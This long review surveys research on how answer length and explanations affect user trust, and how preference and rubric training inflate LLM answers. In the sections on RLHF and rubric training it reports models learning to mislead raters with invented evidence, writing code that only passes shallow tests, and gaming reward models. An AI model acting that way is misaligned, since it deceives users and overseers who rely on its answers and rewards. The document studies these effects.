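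Learning is measured by what people can do later without the answer in front of them. A student may like a complete solution because it saves effort, but then fail a similar problem in an exam.

Decision quality depends on how much harm each mistake causes. An answer about headaches could describe nine harmless causes well and leave out the one that needs emergency care. Most readers would be unaffected by the omission and might rate the answer highly, but it could seriously harm a few.

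Finally, researchers can measure the time people need to finish a task, which a rater with no task waiting may ignore.

### Longer explanations and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a model's answer and their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to check the answers.

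The researchers had the models write nine explanations for each answer, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. The shortest was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The short version added a brief reason and typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long version had 64 to 115. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, each with one explanation, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right.

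Participants were more confident when the explanation sounded more certain and when it was longer. Compared with assuming no difference, the data were over 100 times as likely if short explanations inspired more confidence than bare statements, and 25 times as likely if long explanations inspired more confidence than short ones.

But participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with bare statements. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Both figures are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, partly because the researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60.

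The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers were a better guide to correctness than the text participants read, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and their confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely. A few words stating the model's confidence may therefore help a reader more than another 80 words of reasons.

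The long explanations in this experiment included reasons that the bare statements lacked, so the two differed in content as well as length. The experiment shows that these reasons didn't help people who couldn't check them, though an expert might have done better. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

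### Explanations for right and wrong answers

An explanation can still make people more accurate if it persuades them to accept an answer that happens to be right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the harm done by explanations of wrong answers. They asked 308 people questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight prepared answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

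The table shows how often participants accepted the answers. We can use these rates to estimate how accurate readers would be overall with a chatbot that is right half the time and with one that is right 90% of the time, assuming they behave the same way with both.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Reader's accuracy, chatbot 50% right | Reader's accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
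|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations raised overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 29% of the time. But most of this benefit came from the chatbot's reliability, not from any skill readers gained. Links to sources, however, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

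In some rows, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer was therefore often what participants already believed. With easier questions, people would have had less to gain from an explanation of the right answer.

Participants rated answers with explanations as about equally well justified whether the answers were right (5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7) or wrong (5.51). Without an explanation or sources, right answers were rated 2.58 and wrong ones 2.81. A developer who collected only these ratings would correctly conclude that people prefer answers with explanations, but could not tell which explanations had misled them.

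The explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. A follow-up might have exposed some of the errors.

Differences in time spent complicate the comparison. Sources added an average of about 21 seconds per question and explanations about 6, though the 81-word explanation about Brazil would take 19 seconds to read. Participants may have skimmed, but those who saw no explanation also spent time writing follow-up questions, so the times don't show how much anyone read.

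### False trust

People might judge more accurately whether an answer is correct if the explanation also gave reasons to doubt it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

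Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. After each question, those four groups said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgments | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
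| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

Participants called the one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other kind of explanation, but they judged answers more accurately with two of the other kinds. Participants who saw the full reasoning were more likely to accept the answer when they called the reasoning helpful, accepting it 86.7% of the time. They judged correctly 55.8% of the time in those cases, compared with 66.7% when they called the reasoning unhelpful.

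Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided arguments could easily be due to chance, and even the fall to 46.9% is uncertain. People also judged answers correctly more often with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%).

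*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, but it used two language models in place of human non-expert readers of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The paper reports that written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, while confidence rose even when the text had no useful content.

The results were less clear on one task, in which the models estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% of the time when they also had an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The data raised confidence more than the explanation did. Lukassen and colleagues used only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as readers, so their results are at best a reason to run the same tests on people.

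Training a model on human approval, as RLHF does, can make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

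In the passage task, the trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by cherry-picking or inventing evidence. In the programming task, the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. These behaviors are distinct from writing more, so removing the influence of length wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

### Long replies from a tutor

Yes-or-no questions can't show whether people learn from an answer. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, the study in which students seemed to understand less after longer replies, comes closer to showing this, though it didn't test what they had learned. The researchers used records of 152 university students who asked GPT-4o mini for help with programming assignments. They found 1,718 occasions when a student was still confused after a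 reply, and looked at the model's next reply and the student's response.

These replies averaged 442 words. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student would show understanding (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration (an analogy, comparison or example) was associated with about twice the odds of understanding (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.23 to 3.51).

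Students showed understanding on 11.7% of occasions, which is odds of 0.13 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.80 gives a probability of about 9.6%, so 100 extra words are associated with a fall of about two percentage points. Multiplying the original odds by 2.08 gives a probability of about 22%.

The study can't show that the extra words caused the difference, because reply length was not randomized. Suppose the tutor wrote 340-word replies about easy problems and 540-word replies about hard ones, and 14% of students showed understanding after the shorter replies and 9.4% after the longer ones. The odds ratio for each 100 words would then be 0.80 even if length had no effect. Similarly, some problems may be both easier to illustrate with an example and easier to understand. Only 90 of the replies had any concrete elaboration.

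The measure of understanding is another difficulty, because it counted students as understanding if they said so or moved to a new topic without showing confusion. A student who gave up and moved on would count as understanding, and one who found a long reply interesting and asked more about it might not. The student showed neither understanding nor renewed confusion on 62.5% of occasions.

### Clinicians' choices and their safety ratings

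Doctors should be better than most raters at recognising harmful answers, and mistakes in their field can have serious consequences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 730 clinicians made between 13 models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure. The answers they preferred tended to be longer.

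Clinicians most preferred GPT-OSS 120B, but it failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8%. A hospital that chose the most preferred model could therefore get more harmful answers. However, the models were not all given the same questions. Some had to interpret electrocardiograms, and those answers failed far more often, so Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the failure rates to compare the models directly.

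Single choices tell a different story. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with the same clinician's ratings:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The clinicians rarely chose an answer they rated less safe or less accurate. When they rated the two answers differently on accuracy, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 39% to 46% of choices, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer was no safer or more accurate than the other. But most of these were ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe can reasonably choose the clearer one.

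The agreement may also be inflated, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings. An overall impression could have influenced both, as in the halo effect. No one followed patients to find out which answers would have led to better care.

The researchers also compared how well different features predicted the choices, using a statistic that is 0 when the features predict nothing and approaches 1 when they predict every choice. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call "surface" features, scored slightly higher, at 0.588. But completeness isn't a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that presentation mattered more than safety. All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the two separate scores, so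 much of what the two sets predicted was the same.

Long answers also failed on accuracy more often than short ones (49.6% against 24.1%). As with the tutor, difficult cases may have led to both longer answers and more mistakes. The study gives hospitals good reason to check safety separately from preference, but it doesn't show that the clinicians preferred unsafe answers or that length misled them.

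### Long replies within a conversation

Length may also do harm that a rater of single answers never sees, because each reply becomes part of the text the model works from in later turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models of the time and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split 600 complete requests, including programming tasks and school mathematics problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time.

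In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he will take to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight. A model could reply briefly by asking how many snowballs he needs. If it writes a full solution instead, it has to assume the number and the rate, and those assumptions stay in the conversation alongside what the user says later.

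Performance fell by an average of 39% when the models received the request in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording wasn't the main problem. Laban and colleagues name overly long replies as one of four likely causes, because longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The other three are answering too early, relying too much on earlier wrong attempts, and neglecting the middle of the conversation.

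A further test suggests that the earlier conversation lowers the score even when the final message contains all the information. At the end of some conversations, the user repeated every piece of the request in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 out of 100 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the reminder. It scored 90.9 when given the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation.

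The researchers didn't vary reply length alone, so they can't say how much of the damage came from length. A short reply with a wrong assumption could also mislead a model, and a long reply that listed its assumptions might let the user correct them. Newer models may handle such conversations better. Still, a rater comparing opening replies might prefer the full solution over the question about snowballs, even though the question would be more likely to lead to a correct answer.

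### When fuller answers help

Fuller answers did improve outcomes in several of these studies. In the experiment with prepared answers, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 11 points when the answer was right, and sources helped whether the answer was right or wrong. The exam participants judged answers more accurately with every kind of explanation than with none, and did slightly better with the model's full reasoning than with a summary. In the web searches described earlier, the longest extracts saved time for people looking for a fact.

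One difference between helpful and unhelpful additions is whether they give the user what they need or only argue for the answer. "No" completely answers the question about Brazil and the rest only justifies it, while the steps in the radiator instructions are what the user needs. Much of the evidence that long answers mislead people comes from questions with one-word answers, so it may not apply to instructions, plans or advice.

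When the extra words are an argument, they help readers judge the answer only if they would have looked different had the answer been wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $t$ is what the reader notices in the explanation, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid t)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid t)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(t\mid\text{right})}{P(t\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong answers have explanations with no visible fault. A reader who sees no fault in an explanation should still put the chance that the answer is right at 70%, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to have such explanations. If half of the wrong answers had explanations with a visible fault instead, seeing no fault would raise the chance to 82%.

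A longer answer can include information that shows it is wrong, as in the question about Brazil. The wrong answer is that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gives the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the twelve for right answers did. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

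The same reasoning explains why sources and counterarguments can help readers judge an answer. A source is less likely to support a wrong answer than a right one, provided the model hasn't invented or misread it. Arguments against an answer should be stronger when the answer is wrong. But an argument written to defend whatever answer the model gave may be equally persuasive whether that answer is right or wrong, in which case it can make readers more confident but not more accurate.

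Readers also have to be able to use what a longer answer adds. Only about a quarter of the participants who had sources clicked on one. A physicist could spot a false step in an exam solution that a high school graduate would miss, so a long explanation could help the physicist and mislead the graduate. The value of the extra text also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. Going by the experiment with prepared answers, sources alone would be best if the chatbot is right half the time, and sources with an explanation would be best if it is right 90% of the time.

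### An experiment to separate length from content

None of these studies varied length and content separately and then measured what people did. An experiment that did both would show whether people also do better with the longer answers they prefer.

Suppose participants have to choose the cheapest of six bank accounts for a customer whose habits they read about. A chatbot's answer explains how the accounts charge fees. The researchers prepare four versions, which differ in how many relevant rules they explain and how many words they use:

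| | 150 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Three rules | Three rules, explained once | The same three rules, with restatement |
| Six rules | Six rules, explained tersely | The same six rules, explained at length |

Comparing versions in the same row isolates the effect of length, and comparing versions in the same column isolates the effect of content. To check that the rewriting hasn't changed the content, people who don't know the study's purpose should first list the rules they find in each version. The researchers would discard any pair in a row whose lists differ.

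Each participant in one group would receive a randomly chosen version of the answer and use it to choose an account. The researchers would record whether the choice was right, how much money a wrong choice would cost the customer, and how long the participant took to choose. To measure learning, the same participants would choose an account for a new customer a week later, without the answer. Another group would only say which version they prefer, as raters do.

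The researchers could then fit the same formula to the preferences and to each outcome:

$$Y=\mu+b\,L+c\,F+d\,LF+e$$

Here $L$ is 1 for the 300-word versions and 0 for the others, $F$ is 1 for the versions with six rules and 0 for the others, and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. The weight $b$ is the effect of length when there are three rules, $c$ is the effect of adding three rules at 150 words, and $d$ shows whether length matters more with six rules than with three.

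If people prefer the longer version of the same three rules but take more time and don't choose better accounts, they have a length bias. If the longer version also leads to better choices, restatement makes the rules easier to understand, and the preference is justified. If people prefer longer versions only when these contain more rules, they are rewarding information rather than length. The terse version with six rules helps check this last result, because fitting them into 150 words could make them hard to follow.

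A third group would choose an account, learn whether the choice was right, and then compare the versions. If the preference for restatement disappeared in this group, raters who hadn't used the answers probably misjudged them. If it remained, people may simply enjoy reading the longer version.

The researchers should also insert one false rule into a copy of each version and ask participants whether they trust the answer. This would show whether restating a false rule makes people more likely to believe it, and whether three additional rules help them notice the error. They should repeat the experiment with other tasks, including one where the complete answer is a single word and one where the user has to follow instructions.

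Such an experiment needs many participants. If 70% of people choose correctly with the short versions and 75% with the long ones, the researchers would need about 1,250 people at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting that length helps five points more with six rules than with three would take about four times as many people. The exam study had 25 people in each group, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a five-point one.

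## What happens when training optimises the preference

Even if such an experiment showed that people mostly prefer the answers that help them, training on those preferences might not make answers more helpful. A score that ranks existing answers well may be unreliable for the answers a model writes once it has learned to raise that score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

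Regressional Goodhart occurs because no proxy matches its goal exactly, so selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. If a reward model gives some credit for length, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is probably good, but probably also longer than necessary. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to overcome, because a developer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Both can be right, since discounting a score gives a more realistic estimate of the chosen answer's quality but doesn't improve the answer.

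Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy to values where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, raters who compare answers of 100 to 400 words may usually find the longer one better. A reward model that learns a linear relation between length and score from these comparisons will give a very high score to a 2,000-word answer, though no rater judged one that long.

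In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal. Adding a missing step makes the radiator instructions both longer and better, but padding only makes them longer.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If visitors to Arena favour longer answers, a company can raise its rank by entering a wordier version of its model, which makes the ranking a worse guide to quality.

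### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise a score is to have a model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-$n$ sampling. Let quality $Q$ and length $L$ follow normal distributions with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the proxy be

$$M=Q+0.5L.$$

The proxy contains quality itself, plus an unearned bonus for length. Its variance is $1+0.25+0.5=1.75$, so its correlations with quality and length are

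$$\text{corr}(Q,M)=\frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.75}}=0.945,\qquad \text{corr}(L,M)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.75}}=0.756.$$

The best of 10 answers by any measure is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on that measure. For 100 answers the figure is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. To find the gain in something else, we multiply by its correlation with the measure. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the results are:

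| Answers to choose from | Quality gain, picking by $Q$ | Quality gain, picking by $M$ | Words, picking by $Q$ | Words, picking by $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 377 | 416 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 425 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 462 | 545 |

Picking answers by the proxy gives 94.5% of the quality gain from picking by quality, but 1.5 times the growth in length. Quality rises however many answers there are to choose from, so the extra length doesn't mean that the proxy made answers worse. Even always keeping the longest answer would give half of the possible quality gain.

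The same is true of training in this example. In the exact solution given earlier for a trained model, average quality rises by $1.25/\beta$ and average length by $1/\beta$, while their spread and correlation stay the same. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model (a smaller $\beta$) therefore makes answers longer but also better on average.

### How optimisation can do harm

Optimisation does harm only if something changes outside the usual range. Suppose readers don't mind length up to 400 words, but beyond that an answer loses $0.3$ times the square of its excess length, measured in standard deviations of 100 words. A 500-word answer loses 0.3 and a 600-word answer loses 1.2. Only about 16% of the starting model's answers exceed 400 words, and the average loss across all its answers is 0.02, so raters comparing those answers would hardly notice it, and the proxy would stay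 the same.

| $1/\beta$ | Average words | Rise in proxy score | Rise in real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 500 | 3.50 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 600 | 5.25 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 700 | 7.00 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 800 | 8.75 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 900 | 10.50 | −0.28 |

The real value of the answers peaks at around 600 words and eventually falls below its starting level. The proxy score keeps rising at the same rate throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would have no reason to stop training.

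Rare but very large errors in the score can also do harm, even if the relationship between length and quality stays linear. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores does little damage. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the answers with the highest scores tend to be worse than those scoring slightly lower.

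A cruder example shows why. Suppose a reward model scores quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is a rambling text of ordinary quality that it overrates by 10 points. Picking the best-scoring of 100 answers raises quality by 2.27 standard deviations on average, because the 100 rarely include a rambling answer. Picking the best-scoring of 1,000 raises it by only 1.37, because there is a 63% chance that they include at least one, and then a rambling answer always scores highest.

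### Length in early models trained on preferences

Longer answers were already a side effect of training on human preferences when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. One post came from a man nervous about a first date. A model trained only on example summaries wrote 25 words about going to the beach with a girl and what to bring. The model trained on human preferences wrote 28, adding that this was his first ever date and that it was tomorrow, but it also copied his closing "Thanks!".

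People preferred the largest trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after the researchers controlled for length. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on examples. Raters also scored its summaries higher for accuracy and coherence. But the researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens and used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48. This left little room for the summaries to grow, so the study provides little evidence about lengths far outside the usual range.

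Singhal and colleagues studied models that could write longer answers, using three preference datasets: WebGPT (human choices between answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations in which a program generated both the better and the worse reply). To separate the effect of length from other factors, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

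| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

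In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and training then more than doubled the length of answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, which likely explains the effect. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

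The models in the last row were trained to reach a target length, with no learned reward model, and did about as well as models trained on the learned reward. Training for length must have changed more than length, because simply picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave win rates of just 48%, 57% and 52%. The result therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward measured only length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model ruled out simple repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

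The experiments show that training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one, but they don't show that answers got worse. Win rates rose, but the judges were language models used in place of human raters, and they may have favoured longer answers themselves.

### Scores that rise and then fall

To see whether optimisation eventually does harm, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model while tracking the gold model's scores.

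The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_{\text{bon}}d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model and the two constants depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it also predicted the results with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$ fitted well. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed or reduced the fall.

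Gao and colleagues prove that if the only problem is independent, normally distributed error in the reward model's score, the gold score has to keep rising. The gold score fell, so something else must have gone wrong, and they think it was mainly extremal Goodhart. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are always better because this was true of the answers it was trained on. They add in a footnote that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

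That footnote is their only direct evidence about length. The experiments measured the combined effect of all the flaws in the smaller reward models, and length may have been a small part of it. The method also couldn't detect a bias that the gold model shared. If the gold model itself overrated long answers, as raters may, its score could keep rising while answers became less useful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people really want and that their experiments don't cover this.

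### Rubrics that mostly reward content

Many developers now try to avoid vague preferences by using a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular question. A language model called a verifier checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that ask for particular content can favour longer answers even though no criterion mentions length. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts that should appear and one for making no false claims. A short answer with four of the facts and no false claims scores 0.5. An answer three times as long, with seven of the facts and three false claims, scores 0.7.

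*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports this imbalance in medical rubrics. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on such rubrics with a fairly reliable verifier. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. It met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

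Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
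| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is the clearest recent evidence that a reward can keep rising while answers get longer and worse, but the judges' instructions weaken it. The judges had to penalise padding and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Those instructions would naturally lead them to mark down the longer answers, and no person compared the two sets. The preference for the original model was also much weaker on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors. Answers on that test became 1.7 times as long, instead of 2.8 times, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the questions where a majority picked a winner.

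Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, as in the earlier calculation of how errors add up. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and suggest testing the cause by changing the weights of the criteria or adding more criteria about what to avoid.

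When training used a weaker verifier, which often gave credit for criteria the answer hadn't met, medical answers became 4.1 times as long. A better verifier helped but didn't solve the problem.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts that had complicated instructions. Experts wrote an average of 7.4 criteria for each prompt. The researchers trained a model on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the other 81. Its answers shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the number that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, which a model can often meet without adding content.

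Training can shorten responses as well as lengthen them, depending on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about sound recordings. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its responses shrank almost to nothing. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning, but without a length penalty, the responses grew without limit. These responses were largely working rather than text meant for a reader. The reward models that Fein and colleagues found penalising verbose solutions could likewise train a model to write too little. A length penalty can also cause problems, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed after adding one.

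### What a change in style can show

Outside the company that trains a model, people usually can't see the reward. They see only that a new release writes differently from the last one, and may infer that the developer rewarded length. How good that inference is depends on where the growth occurs. Suppose an old model and two possible successors answer the same two questions:

| | Year a bridge opened | Why bridges sway | Average |
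|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 words | 200 words | 106 |
| Successor A | 92 words | 280 words | 186 |
| Successor B | 12 words | 360 words | 186 |

Both successors write 80 more words per answer on average. Successor A adds words to every answer, including one that needed only to give a year, which suggests something in its training favoured length itself. Successor B adds words only where readers may want more detail, so its developer may have rewarded information.

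This comparison is better at raising suspicion than at removing it. Suppose a reward model pays the same amount $w$ for every word, whatever the question. If the lengths of the starting model's answers to a question follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the exact solution increases the average length by

$$\Delta L=\frac{w\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

How much the answers grow depends on how much their lengths already varied. If $w/\beta=0.02$, answers about the year, with a standard deviation $s$ of 5 words, grow by 0.5 words, while answers about swaying, with a standard deviation of 60, grow by 72. A pure reward for length can therefore produce much the same pattern as successor B. A better test is to divide the growth by $s^2$. If the result is the same for every question, as it is here, the pattern fits a reward for length. An outsider can run this test only with access to the starting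 model, because it requires sampling many answers to each question.

Causes other than preference training can also lengthen answers. The developer may have added longer example answers to the data used before preference training, or made a product decision, such as instructing the model to end each reply with an offer of further help, which would lengthen every answer by about the same amount. Users may have started asking harder questions. Researchers can rule out harder questions by giving both models the same ones, and can rule out some product decisions by running the models without the developer's hidden instructions. To rule out the example answers, they need to compare the model just before and just after preference training, as Singhal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues did. Even then, they need to examine the reward to learn which feature raised it.

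### Llama 4, GPT-4o and later releases

When Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena. An experimental chat version had earned that score, and Meta released a different version for download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons with other models and said that style and tone had been an important factor in the results.

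Both versions of Meta's model existed at the same time, so a change in users can't explain the difference between them. The case resembles adversarial Goodhart, since Meta had a commercial interest in a high rank and entered a version tuned to the kind of judgment that determines rank. But Meta did not publish the reward or the data behind the experimental version, so we can't tell from its style whether training favoured length, a friendly tone or something correlated with both. Visitors may also really have enjoyed talking to it more.

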